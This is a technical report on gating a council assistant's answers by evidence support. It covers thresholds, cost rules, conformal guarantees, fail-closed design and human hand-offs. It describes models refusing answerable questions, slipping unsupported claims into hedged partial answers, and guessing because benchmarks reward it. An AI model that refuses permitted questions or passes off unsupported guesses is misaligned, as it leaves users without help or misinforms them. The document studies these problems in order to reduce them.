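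**Agreement between sources** can expose a single false page. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, have the model answer from separate groups of passages and then combine the answers. For some questions, they can prove a minimum answer quality if the number of false passages is limited, however an attacker words them. Separating the passages makes it harder to answer questions that need facts from several of them, and the model has to run several times. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* proposes having several models debate the documents instead, but a large gap remains when false documents outnumber true ones.

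Counting pages is also a poor way to measure agreement. Ten pages that copied the same old leaflet are one source, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that messages with a shared origin may carry much less independent information than their number suggests. Such copies easily sway models. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people and places. Most of the models favoured government sources over social media users, but all 13 switched to the social media version when it appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same account. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but usually didn't restore their original preference. Many council rules have only one real source, so requiring two would block correct answers.

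**Comparison with the model's own knowledge** works best for well-known facts. Chen and colleagues had the model give one answer from the passages and one from its own knowledge, identify the claim on which they differed, and choose between them. This raised Gemini's accuracy from 63.0% to 78.1%, though simply telling it to override passages that conflict with established facts reached 73.5%. Accuracy did not clearly improve when the false passages had altered dates.

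That weakness matters because spotting outdated guidance depends largely on dates. Models are also least accurate about recent changes. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered every question about long-settled medical changes but 87% of those about recent ones, and GPT-4o fell from 100% to 76%. A newly corrected page is therefore most likely to conflict with what a model learned in training. That training may not cover the hours of one council's bus pass, or the model may give another council's rule instead. When the model's answer conflicts with the page, the council would do better to have an editor check the page than to have the assistant refuse the user.

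## Setting the threshold: answering more questions against giving fewer wrong answers

Even a good grader gives some supported drafts low scores and some unsupported drafts high ones. The threshold the operator chooses determines which mistake the assistant makes more often. With a higher threshold, the assistant gives fewer wrong answers but also turns away more people it could have helped.

### Coverage and the wrong-answer rate

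Two quantities depend on the threshold, *t*:

- **Coverage**, *c*(*t*), is the number of released answers divided by the number of questions.
- **The wrong-answer rate**, *r*(*t*), is the number of wrong answers released divided by the number of answers released. Papers often call it selective risk.

In this invented example, a council's assistant writes 1,000 drafts, and the passages support 800 of them. We assume for now that every supported draft is right and every unsupported one is wrong. The table sorts the drafts into four bands by score. The last two columns of each row show the results if the gate releases that band and every band above it.

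| Score band | Drafts | Supported | Share supported | Coverage | Wrong-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 566 | 560 | 98.9% | 56.6% | 1.1% |
| High | 174 | 160 | 92.0% | 74.0% | 2.7% |
| Low | 120 | 60 | 50.0% | 86.0% | 9.3% |
| Lowest | 140 | 20 | 14.3% | 100% | 20.0% |

If the council sets the threshold at the bottom of the "high" band, the gate stops 90% of the unsupported drafts and 10% of the supported ones. It releases 740 answers, 20 of them unsupported (2.7%), and refuses 260 questions, 80 of them needlessly.

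A risk-coverage curve plots the wrong-answer rate against coverage, with one point for each threshold. Changing the threshold only moves the assistant along its curve, so the council needs a better grader, search or model to get fewer wrong answers at the same coverage. If the grader scored drafts at random, the curve would be flat, and about 20% of the released answers would be wrong however many questions the gate refused.

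Raising the threshold cannot increase coverage, but it can increase the wrong-answer rate. If 20 of 740 answers are wrong, the rate is 2.7%. If the 100 lowest-scoring answers were all right, raising the threshold to refuse them would leave 20 wrong answers among 640, or 3.1%.

Curves from real tests differ greatly in shape. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) tested a grader trained to judge how risky the evidence is, using a deliberately biased version of Natural Questions. The system's accuracy on the questions it answered was 52.6% when it answered everything, 62.0% when it refused the least certain 20%, and 78.0% when it refused half. Per 100 questions, the first 20 refusals therefore removed about 17 wrong answers and three right ones, and the next 30 removed about 19 wrong answers and 11 right ones. A standard relevance score gave a nearly flat curve on the same test.

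*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) reports a much flatter curve for models that rated their own knowledge. Eleven models took a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions, without retrieval. For each question, a model listed the facts it needed, rated its confidence in each fact, and answered if the average rating reached the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cut coverage from 94.5% to 87.6% but raised accuracy on the answered questions only from 88.5% to 89.7%. The paper classes 69% of the refusals at 0.9 as needless ("lost value"), compared with 31% in the council example.

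Some scores can't reach a strict target at any useful coverage. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested scores based on how much a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question several times. Some models repeated the same wrong answer every time, so many right and wrong answers got identical scores, and no threshold could separate them. For one model on biomedical questions, such scores could not bring the wrong-answer rate down to 15% without refusing nearly everything.

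### The cost rule

The curve shows which combinations are possible, but choosing among them requires a judgement about how bad a wrong answer is compared with a refusal. Let *W* be the cost of a wrong answer and *R* the cost of a refusal, and count a right answer as costing nothing. If a draft has probability *p* of being right, releasing it costs (1 − *p*)*W* on average, while refusing costs *R*. The assistant should therefore answer only if

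(1 − *p*)*W* < *R*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *R*/*W*.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) traces the theory behind this rule to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a recognition system should reject an input.

If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a refusal (*W* = 10, *R* = 1), the assistant should answer only when *p* is above 0.9. In the council example, 92% of answers in the "high" band are right but only 50% in the "low" band, so the threshold belongs at the bottom of the "high" band. With that threshold, 20 wrong answers and 260 refusals give a total penalty of 20 × 10 + 260 = 460. The total would be 940 if the gate also released the "low" band, 494 if it released only the "highest" band, and 2,000 with no gate.

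In the same figures, the gate prevents 180 wrong answers and causes 260 refusals, so it is worth having only if a wrong answer is more than 260/180 = 1.44 times as bad as a refusal. But some unsupported answers are right anyway. If half are, the gate prevents only 90 wrong answers, and a wrong answer must be more than 2.9 times as bad as a refusal. Şenol's results imply almost the same ratio. Ordinary step-by-step prompting gave wrong answers to 13.1% of all questions. With the 0.9 threshold, 8.9% got wrong answers and 12.3% were refused, or about three refusals for each wrong answer avoided.

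The rule needs an accurate probability that a draft is right, which few graders provide. A model's stated confidence is not a reliable replacement. In Kotte's tests of six open models, average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while average error ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the task. An operator can instead estimate the probability by having staff label a sample of drafts as right or wrong and measuring the share that are right in each score band, as in the table.

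### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models use a different penalty rule without stating it, giving one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A refusal is then penalised as much as a wrong answer, so *R* = *W* and the cut-off is zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a model can never maximise its expected score on such a test by abstaining, because any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score.

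They argue that this helps explain why models still make things up, because developers train and choose models to do well on these tests. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. The argument also applies to retrieval-augmented assistants, because this scoring rewards a guess whenever the search fails to find the answer.

Operators can make the same mistake when they evaluate a gate. If half of the council's unsupported drafts are right, the assistant gives 900 right answers without the gate and 730 with it. A manager who tracked only right answers would switch the gate off, even though it cuts wrong answers from 100 to 10.

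As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer scores one point, "I don't know" scores zero and a wrong answer loses *L* points. Answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of nine gives a cut-off of 0.9, the same as for *W* = 10 and *R* = 1.

The group later tested this idea on 4,326 factual questions in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Four leading models each wrote two answers and abstained if the two disagreed. This check lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so an ordinary leaderboard would score the model lower with the check. When each error lost a point, the check raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty in the question, without the check, raised the score from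 0.05 to 0.18.

Models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of three and nine, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering. An operator therefore can't set a threshold just by telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. Training may help. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

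### The minimum refusal rate

An operator may prefer to set a target, such as "no more than 5% of our answers may be wrong", instead of estimating costs. The operator can then calculate the minimum refusal rate needed to meet that target even with a perfect grader.

Let μ be the wrong-answer rate without a gate and α the target. Suppose the gate releases a share *c* of the drafts. At most α*c* of all the drafts can be both wrong and released, so at least μ − α*c* must be both wrong and refused. That can't exceed the share refused, 1 − *c*, so

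μ − α*c* ≤ 1 − *c*, which means that the refusal rate 1 − *c* is at least (μ − α)/(1 − α).

To cut the share of answers that are wrong from 20% to 5%, the council must refuse at least 0.15/0.95, or 15.8%, of questions. Out of 1,000 questions, a perfect grader would refuse only 158, all with wrong drafts, leaving 842 answers, of which 42 (5%) would be wrong. The gate in the example reaches 2.7% by refusing 260 questions. The minimum for that rate is about 178, so a better grader could avoid up to 82 of those refusals.

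Kotte calculated this minimum for a target error rate of 10% among answered questions. On TriviaQA, the models were wrong 44% of the time on average and would have to refuse at least 38% of the questions. On a version of Natural Questions, they were wrong 80% of the time and would have to refuse at least 78%. The models were small or medium-sized and answered from memory, so a good retrieval-augmented assistant should start from a much lower error rate.

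The calculation takes a minute and can save a council a lot of pointless tuning. If the minimum is too high, no threshold will help, and the council needs to improve its pages, search or model so that fewer drafts are wrong.

### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

The obvious way to meet a target is to label some past drafts and choose the lowest threshold that meets it on them. But the chosen threshold may have met the target partly by luck, and new questions may turn out worse. Conformal risk control, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, adds a small safety margin and proves a guarantee. For a gate, it works as follows:

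1. Collect *n* past questions with their drafts and scores, and label each draft right or wrong.
2. For each possible threshold, count the wrong drafts that the gate would release, *k*.
3. Keep the thresholds for which (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is at most α.
4. Use the lowest of these, since it answers the most questions.

Adding 1 to *k* counts the next question as a wrong release. Even then, wrong releases make up at most a share α of the *n* + 1 questions. If the next question comes from the same mix as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so the chance that it is a wrong release is at most α. The proof also requires that raising the threshold never increases the number of wrong releases, which is true of any gate.

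Suppose the council labels the 1,000 drafts from the example and sets α at 5%. It can then allow up to 49 wrong releases, because (49 + 1)/(1,000 + 1) is just under 5%. Releasing the top two bands lets through 20 wrong drafts, which is within the limit, but releasing the whole "low" band as well lets through 80, which exceeds it. With 100 labelled drafts, the council could allow only four wrong releases. With fewer than 19, no threshold would qualify, and the gate would have to refuse everything.

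The guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of labelled examples, so one council's threshold can still miss the target. It also limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, counting refusals as harmless. In the example, that share is 20 in 1,000, or 2.0%, while 2.7% of released answers are wrong. The gap can be much larger. If a gate releases answers to only 10% of questions and half of those answers are wrong, the error rate by this measure is 5%.

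The basic method can't guarantee a limit on the share of released answers that are wrong, because that share can rise as the threshold rises. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a version that can. Its guarantee is looser by an amount that depends on how far the threshold would move if one labelled example were removed. That amount should be small when there are many labelled examples and the grader ranks them well.

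Another approach is to test whether a threshold meets the target, as Jia, Ye and colleagues (2026) do in *BalanceRAG*. The council's gate released 740 answers with 20 wrong. If its true wrong-answer rate were 5%, about 37 would be wrong on average, and the chance of 20 or fewer would be below 1%. The council can therefore be confident that the rate is below 5%. It can't be confident that the rate is below 3%, because a gate with a 3% rate would release 20 or fewer wrong answers more than a third of the time. An operator who tries many thresholds needs a stricter test, since one of them may pass by luck.

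BalanceRAG applies such tests to an assistant that answers from memory when confident, searches when it isn't, and abstains if it is still unsure. The method is designed to meet its target at least 90% of the time. Over 100 random splits of the data, two small models achieved that rate at every target. A council that releases only supported answers would have to remove the answer-from-memory step, but it could apply the same tests to a single threshold.

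The threshold can also apply to claims instead of whole answers. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that splits an answer into claims and deletes those with low scores. It sets the threshold so that everything left is factual with a chosen probability. If the grader gave "at any time" a low score in the bus-pass draft, the method would delete that claim and leave the correct statement that the pass is free. However, the original version scores claims by their similarity to the passages, which often misses small but important errors.

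A guarantee about the passages doesn't apply to the answers. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that a threshold on a score for whether a question is answerable couldn't guarantee a wrong-answer rate below 31% for any model tested, because models also get answerable questions wrong. The paper adds a second score, for confidence in the answer, which must pass its own threshold.

### When the guarantee fails

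These guarantees hold only if new questions resemble the labelled ones. When they did in Kotte's tests, at most about one in 260 certified thresholds missed its target across five random splits of the data. Kotte then set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, for example from TriviaQA to Natural Questions. The fixed thresholds missed a 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers.

That result partly reflects how hard the new datasets were. The models were wrong on at least 40% of each, so any gate would have had to refuse at least a third of the inputs to meet the target. The thresholds that met it refused almost everything. A council is more likely to face gradual changes, such as new rules each April or a new kind of question, but these can also break a guarantee. In a milder test, where the data changed over the course of a dataset, fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 cases.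 A method that adjusted the threshold after each result missed it in one.

Kotte also tested a monitor that received feedback on whether each draft was right, including the drafts it withheld. It met the target in all 16 transfers. Kotte proves that no method can guarantee the target under arbitrary change if it receives feedback only on the answers it releases. A council should therefore have staff label samples of both refused and released drafts, and set the threshold again whenever it changes its model, search or rules.

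A guaranteed limit on wrong answers also depends on the accuracy of the labels used to set the threshold. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, studied models that turn questions into database queries. Such queries are usually labelled by running them on one database and comparing the result with the expected one, but a wrong query can return the right result by chance. Liu and colleagues used these labels to set thresholds meant to ensure that at most 10% of questions got a wrong answer. When two experts judged the answers, 20.0% of questions had got a wrong answer from one model and 17.2% from another.

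Many assistants have the same problem, because having another model label the drafts is cheaper than paying people who know the rules. The guarantee then covers only answers that model would label wrong. If the labels record whether the passages support a draft, they will also miss every answer that repeats an outdated page. A council should have its bus-pass team check a few hundred labels before relying on any guarantee.

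### The harm done by refusals

So far, *R* has been small and fixed. The main objection to strict thresholds is that refusals can do serious harm. A user who gets no answer may turn to an old forum post or a chatbot with no evidence check, or may give up. Someone who gives up may never apply for a bus pass they are entitled to, which could be worse than getting a wrong answer about its hours.

The rule for when to answer can include this harm. Suppose a refusal causes the user some trouble, *h*, and that with probability *q* the user acts on a wrong answer from elsewhere. The total harm from a refusal becomes *R* = *h* + *qW*, and the assistant should answer if *p* > 1 − *q* − *h*/*W*. With *W* = 10 and *h* = 1, the cut-off falls from 0.9 to 0.6 if 30% of refused users act on a wrong answer.

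This can remove most of the gate's benefit. In the council example, if 30% of the 260 refused users act on a wrong answer from elsewhere, that is 78 people. If every unsupported draft is wrong, the gate prevents 180 wrong answers, a net reduction of 102. If half the drafts are right, it prevents only 90, and the net reduction is 12. In that second case, the gate would cause more wrong answers than it prevented if more than about 35% of refused users acted on a wrong answer from elsewhere.

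Şenol defends refusals by comparing them to a physician referring a difficult case to a specialist, which is responsible care rather than failure. The comparison is fair if a specialist is available, so it supports handing the question to someone at the council, which takes staff time but can keep *q* low. It gives much less support to a bare "I can't answer that". Settling the matter requires knowing what users do after a refusal, which Şenol's test does not measure. A council could find out by phoning a few dozen users who received one.

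The threshold can vary with the stakes, which partly answers the objection. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, points out that mistakes in medical advice vary widely in potential harm, although standard measures count them equally. Doshi's method checks answers for risky content, such as treatment instructions or the names of high-risk drugs. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Abstain?*, built a system with two modes. When neither the passages nor the model's memory seems reliable, the system gives its best guess in low-stakes settings and says "I don't know" in high-stakes ones.

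The table applies the cost rule to three questions a council might receive, with invented costs and *R* = 1. The last column assumes that each type of question has the same score bands as the 1,000 drafts.

| Question | *W* | Answer if *p* is above | Bands to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does "concessionary" mean? | 1.5 | 0.33 | Top three |
| Is my bus pass free before 9:30? | 10 | 0.90 | Top two |
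| What is the deadline to appeal against my benefit decision? | 100 | 0.99 | None |

For the appeal deadline, even the "highest" band, in which 98.9% of drafts are right, falls just short. With this grader, the assistant should never answer such questions itself and should send the user straight to a person or to the official page. A single threshold of 0.9 would be too strict for the first question and too lax for the last.

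Varying the threshold with the stakes requires software to estimate them from the question or the draft, and it will sometimes get them wrong. A question about the 8:45 bus looks routine, but the user may need that bus to reach a hospital appointment. Each category also needs its own labelled examples. A council that split 1,000 labelled drafts evenly among ten categories would have 100 for each. With conformal risk control and a 1% target, each category's threshold could not release any wrong drafts among those 100.

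Two or three categories are therefore more practical than ten. How heavily to weigh wrong answers against unanswered questions is also a decision about how to treat the public, so the managers responsible for the service should make it, with advice from its users, rather than leave it to the engineers or the software supplier.

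## Refusing, failing closed and handing the question to a person

At the threshold chosen for the bus-pass example, the council's gate refuses 26% of questions. Whether the gate helps the people who asked them, or only protects the council from giving wrong answers, depends on what those people get instead of an answer. The operator must also decide whether the software should release or withhold the draft when the check itself breaks.

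### What the user can get instead of the draft

Suppose the draft about the bus pass has failed and a second search has found nothing new. The assistant could reply in any of these ways:

| Reply | Bus-pass example | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | "I could not find the hours of this pass on the council's website." | The passages support nothing useful |
| Partial answer | "You can get a free pass, but I cannot confirm the hours." | The supported part is useful on its own |
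| Clarifying question | "Is yours a disabled person's pass or an older person's pass?" | The answer depends on something only the user knows |
| Referral | "The travel team can tell you. Their number is on this page." | Another organisation has the answer, or the user prefers to make contact |
| Hand-off | "I have sent your question to the travel team, who will email you by noon tomorrow." | Someone at the council can find out |

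The best reply for this user is the partial answer and a hand-off. The user has already mentioned being 58 and disabled, and the council has to supply the missing fact, so a clarifying question would not help. It would help someone who asked the same thing without mentioning a disability.

A referral takes no staff time until the user calls, but the user then has to explain everything again, and some users will give up. A referral is the right reply when the council can't answer at all, for example because a neighbouring council issued the pass.

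### Why refusals need fixed wording

A model that writes its own refusals can make new unsupported claims in them. For example, it might write "The council does not publish these hours", which a handful of search results can't establish. It is safer for the software to discard the draft and show text that staff have written in advance.

The Romanian support assistant in *RAGAL* uses a rule to refuse one type of question. If a staff member asks for a current record, such as a beneficiary's fiscal code, the rule intercepts the question before it reaches the model and returns a set reply saying that the assistant has no access to live data. *RAGAL* reports that, with small models, rules of this kind were reliable, while instructions in the prompt were fragile.

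Fixed wording also makes refusals easy to count. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that answers questions from 245 Korean policy reports. A model judging which replies were refusals agreed with human reviewers on only 45 of 80 replies, while a simple rule that looked for a set phrase in a short reply agreed on 67. If the council's software inserts the refusal text itself, it can record every refusal exactly.

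A single refusal message would be too vague, because a user may need to speak to a person if the assistant lacked evidence for an answer, but could just try again after a technical fault. Three messages would cover most cases: the council's pages don't give the answer, the pages disagree, or the assistant can't check its answers at the moment.

### How partial answers let unsupported claims through

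The fixed text can't cover a partial answer, because the model has to write the useful part. Khoeurn and colleagues found that models often write that information is missing and then give something else in its place, such as a figure for the wrong year or region. They call this a hedge. The table compares a plain assistant with three versions of MARO on 10 unanswerable and 90 answerable questions. The ranges cover three runs with the same small model, Qwen3 14B.

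| System | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: hedged | Unanswerable: answered | Answerable: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant, told to refuse with a set sentence | 10 | 0 | 0 | 18–19 |
| MARO, check recorded but not enforced | 0 | 7–9 | 1–3 | 0 |
| MARO with a gate | 5–7 | 3–5 | 0 | 7–11 |
| MARO with a gate and extra passages | 8 | 2 | 0 | 6–8 |

The plain assistant looks best on the unanswerable questions but refused about a fifth of the answerable ones. In about half of those refusals, it had found at least one of the passages the researchers had marked as evidence. It had found all of them in only one case per run, so most of these refusals may have been correct for a gate that requires full support. There were only ten unanswerable questions, so the differences between the two gated versions could easily be due to chance.

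Hedges got past MARO's gate partly because a draft can pass with some unsupported claims. The grader scores a draft by the share of its claims that the passages support, and the gate replaces the draft only if the score is below 0.5. For example, an invented reply to the bus-pass question might read: "I cannot confirm the hours of your pass. Disabled residents of any age get a free pass, the older person's pass is valid only after 9:30, and passes like yours usually have no time limit." The passages support two of its three claims about passes, so it would score 0.67 and go to the user with the guess about time limits included.

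A council should therefore treat a partial answer as a new draft and require support for every claim in it. After the check, the software can add the sentence admitting the gap, so that a grader like RAGAS doesn't count it as an unsupported claim. Even a fully supported partial answer can mislead. For example, a disabled user who reads the 9:30 rule for the older person's pass may think it applies to them. The model should leave out facts about other passes unless the user asked about them.

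### Failing closed

When the check breaks or gives no clear verdict, a gate that fails closed withholds the draft, and one that fails open releases it.

The idea of failing closed comes from computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed "fail-safe defaults" among eight design principles and credited the suggestion to E. Glaser. Under this principle, a system denies access unless it finds a reason to allow it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse people who should get in, and they soon complain, whereas a faulty mechanism for spotting forbidden requests tends to let them through, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

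Whether a gate fails open or closed can depend on a single line of code. If the software blocks a draft only when the verdict is "unsupported", a timeout, a blank reply or a misspelt verdict will release the draft. If it releases a draft only when the verdict is "supported", the same faults will block it.

The argument about noticing mistakes is weaker for an assistant that already refuses thousands of questions, since a few dozen extra refusals won't stand out. The software should log a broken check separately from a finding of no support. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for recording work that people and AI systems share, requires that a considered decision not to answer look different from a timeout or a failure.

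Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle*, objects that refusing is safe only under an unstated assumption. A refusal can't make things worse when a system's purpose is to give out information, because people keep the information they already had, but it can be disastrous when they need to control something. Massacci's main example is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which pilots tried and failed to override software acting on faulty sensor readings.

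A council's assistant gives out information, so it is much closer to the systems of 1975 than to an aircraft. But delay can also harm its users. Someone with a benefit appeal due at midnight is worse off after an hour of refusals, even though they know no less than before. Failing closed is the right default for the council only if a refused user can still reach the official page or a person.

### When the check breaks

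Some commercial safeguards fail open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request to Azure OpenAI still completes without filtering if the filters are down or too slow. The response has the usual success code, and an error message in a separate field reports that filtering did not run. Microsoft lists groundedness detection among these filters and advises developers to check for the error. A council that relies on groundedness detection would have to write its own code to withhold the draft when the error appears.

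Suppose the check breaks on 0.5% of 10,000 daily questions, and the retrieved passages don't support a fifth of the draft answers. That affects 50 drafts a day, about 10 of them unsupported. A system that fails open releases all 50, while one that fails closed withholds them all, including about 40 that the passages support.

The threshold treats a wrong answer as ten times as bad as a refusal. If a refusal counts as one unit of harm, failing open does 100 units a day (ten wrong answers at 10 units each) and failing closed does 50. The two are equal if a wrong answer is five times as bad as a refusal. Failing open would be better for a question about what "concessionary" means, where the ratio is 1.5. These figures assume that every unsupported draft is wrong. If half are right, the two are equal only at a ratio of ten.

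It also assumes that the check breaks at random. Khoeurn and colleagues had a model judge 800 answers from a second set of tests, and seven of the gradings failed because the output was malformed. All seven were for answers to the same two unanswerable questions. The judge was used in a study rather than a live service, but a live check with the same fault would break most often on the drafts that most need checking. If half of the council's 50 drafts lacked support, failing open would cost 250.

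**Timeouts** should be short enough for a waiting user, perhaps a few seconds, and be followed by one retry. A retry would reduce failures from 50 a day to about one every four days if they were independent, but they often aren't. In a separate round of grading by Khoeurn and colleagues, an answer to one of those two questions failed twice. Once the assistant has refused, the software should ignore a late verdict so that the user doesn't get two conflicting replies.

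**Unreadable verdicts** are partly preventable. The judge model in *RAGAL* sometimes reached its output limit before finishing a neatly spaced verdict, and the software could not read the truncated text. The team switched to a compact format with the scores first and the explanation last, and added a simpler reader as a backup. None of the 151 verdicts in the completed evaluation was unreadable. When a verdict still can't be read, the gate should refuse. In MARO, however, an unreadable verdict never triggers a refusal.

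A draft can pass the gate by accident when claims or passages are missing. In Python, a test of whether every item in a list meets a condition returns "true" for an empty list. If the step that splits the draft into claims breaks and returns none, the draft still satisfies the rule that "every claim must have support". The gate should first confirm that there is at least one claim and one passage.

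Passages can also go missing without an error. For weeks, the server in *RAGAL* cut the beginning off long prompts because nobody had set the maximum length. This removed the assistant's rules and the highest-ranked documents, and the team at first blamed the resulting mistakes on a weak model. A grader with the same fault might reject good drafts because the evidence for them was cut off, or approve bad ones because its instructions were missing.

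A grader outage affects every question at once. If 1,000 people ask questions during an hour-long outage, failing open releases about 200 unsupported answers. Failing closed refuses everyone, about 800 of them needlessly, and sending 500 of the 1,000 to staff at six minutes each would take 50 hours of work. A second grader from another supplier would reduce the risk. If both graders fail, the search still works, so the assistant can show links to the pages it found without writing an answer. Staff should then get only urgent questions.

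### Showing text as the model writes it

Many assistants show an answer as the model writes it, which makes the wait feel shorter but lets the user read it before the grader has scored it. This matters most for yes/no questions. If the answer is "Yes, your pass is free at any time", the user can decide to board the 8:45 after reading the first word.

Azure OpenAI offers its groundedness filter only for streamed answers. The service sends text in segments and stops if a filter flags a problem, but the user keeps the text that has already arrived. In an optional faster mode, Microsoft guarantees only that the warning will come within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, so a user could receive the whole 35-character bus-pass draft before the warning.

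The operator could remove the text after a failed check, but some users will already have read it, and a disappearing answer is confusing. Checking and releasing one sentence at a time is a better compromise for long answers, although a later sentence may contain an exception that changes an earlier one. For short answers about its own rules, a council should hold back the whole draft until the check is complete. It can show a message such as "Checking the council's pages" while the user waits. Google designed its grounding check to respond in under half a second, so the delay need not be long.

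### Handing over the question

The law sometimes requires access to a person. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions that software makes alone, and people subject to them can generally ask for human intervention. British law has a similar safeguard, which could apply to an assistant that rejects bus-pass applications but probably not to one that only explains the rules. EU Directive 2023/2673 goes further for financial services sold at a distance, giving customers who deal with an online tool such as a chatbot before signing a contract the right to ask for a person. Even a council with no such duty has a practical reason to offer access to a person, since strict thresholds are hard to defend if users who are refused an answer have no other way to get one.

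**Triggers.** A failed check shouldn't start a hand-off every time, because some users will be satisfied with a partial answer or a link. Four events are good reasons to offer one:

- The draft fails after a second search, and the council could find out the answer.
- The user asks for a person.
- The question is of a type that the assistant never answers itself, such as an appeal deadline.
- The user repeats a question after a refusal.

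The last of these depends on the whole conversation. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, include such decisions in their tests and note that large models used as judges can change their verdicts between runs. Their system counts with ordinary code and gives small models only narrow questions. A council could likewise use code to count the refusals in a conversation and offer to hand over to a person after the second.

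*RAGAL* instead describes an assistant with four tiers: set replies for routine requests, a single search and answer for most questions, a larger model for hard cases, and a person. The software chooses a tier by how closely the question resembles support requests that staff have already resolved. This adds almost no computation, but it doesn't check whether the sources support an answer. The bus-pass question closely resembles questions about the older person's pass, so it might never reach a person.

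One real request to that assistant failed in this way. A user asked for a database change that had no precedent, and the model adapted a script written for a different operation and invented a table name. The team then allowed scripts to be reused only for the same database field. For other requests, the assistant must present the closest past cases, state the limits of its knowledge, and leave questions about the database's structure to the team that runs it. The users are technicians who review every script before running it. *RAGAL* gives no figures for how many questions reach a person or how long replies take, so its tiers are a design to consider rather than evidence that hand-offs work.

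**What to pass on.** The travel team should not have to ask the user to start again. For the bus-pass question, they need:

- the user's own words, including "I am 58 and disabled"
- the three passages, with links and dates
- the reason for the refusal, which is that no passage gives the hours of the disabled person's pass
- what the assistant has already told the user
- how to reach the user, and by when

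The failed draft is less useful and might influence the person who answers. If the software includes the draft, it should mark the unsupported words. The question also contains information about the user's health, so the assistant should tell the user what it will send and to whom. Shahid and colleagues point out the unsolved problem of reconciling the permanent log their protocol keeps for later audits with people's legal right to have their data erased.

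A message in a shared inbox can go unanswered because everyone assumes someone else will answer it. Under the CHAP proposal, one person or team proposes a hand-off with a summary, the next action and anything blocking it, and the case changes hands only when the receiving person or team accepts. The council could have the software alert a named manager if nobody accepts within an hour.

**Out of hours.** At 10 p.m. the travel team has gone home, and the user wants to catch the 8:45 the next morning. CHAP allows the software to send staff a question with a deadline and a default outcome that applies if nobody replies. The default has to be safe. If it were "Yes, travel free", the user would get an unsupported answer whenever nobody replied, and the system would fail open. A better default is a fixed message telling the user that nobody has confirmed the hours yet, that they should be ready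 to pay before 9:30, and that the team will reply by noon. For urgent subjects, such as homelessness, the council needs someone on call or a referral to a service that is open.

### How much staff time hand-offs take

At 10,000 questions a day, the gate's 26% refusal rate means 2,600 refusals. If half of them go to staff and each takes six minutes, staff will spend 1,300 × 6 = 7,800 minutes, or 130 hours, on them each day. That would take 20 people, each working on these cases for six and a half hours a day.

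The threshold changes this figure considerably:

| Bands released | Refusals per day | Staff hours per day | Unsupported answers released per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top three | 1,400 | 70 | 800 |
| Top two | 2,600 | 130 | 200 |
| Highest only | 4,340 | 217 | 60 |

Moving from the top three bands to the top two prevents 600 unsupported answers for 60 extra hours of work, or six minutes per answer prevented. Moving from the top two to the highest alone prevents another 140 for 87 more hours, or about 37 minutes each. A council shouldn't choose the stricter threshold unless it can staff it. With only 100 hours available for 130 hours of work, the queue would grow by 300 cases a day.

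Some of this work is not new, because some of these people would have phoned the council anyway. Of the 2,600 refusals, 800 are needless, and at the same transfer rate these take up 40 of the 130 hours. A better grader would save some of those 40 hours. The council can also reduce the work by improving its website. If 200 of the day's transferred questions were about the hours of the disabled person's pass, adding one sentence to the website could save up to 20 hours a day.

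### Having staff approve every draft

Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales, has a supervisor review every answer drafted by its assistant, Caddy. When an adviser who is helping a client sends a question, Caddy searches trusted websites and drafts an answer with links. A supervisor approves or rejects the draft and can add comments. According to the developers' guide, *Introducing Caddy*, advisers see a draft only if a supervisor has approved it, and otherwise see the supervisor's comments. The adviser then explains the answer to the client. The system fails closed because an unreviewed draft never reaches the adviser.

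Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes a four-to-six-week pilot of an AI tool in six local offices. Supervisors approved 80% of the tool's drafts, and response time fell from ten minutes to four. A later government page, *Caddy*, lists the tool as live and reports that a randomised controlled trial halved response times and doubled advisers' confidence in the responses.

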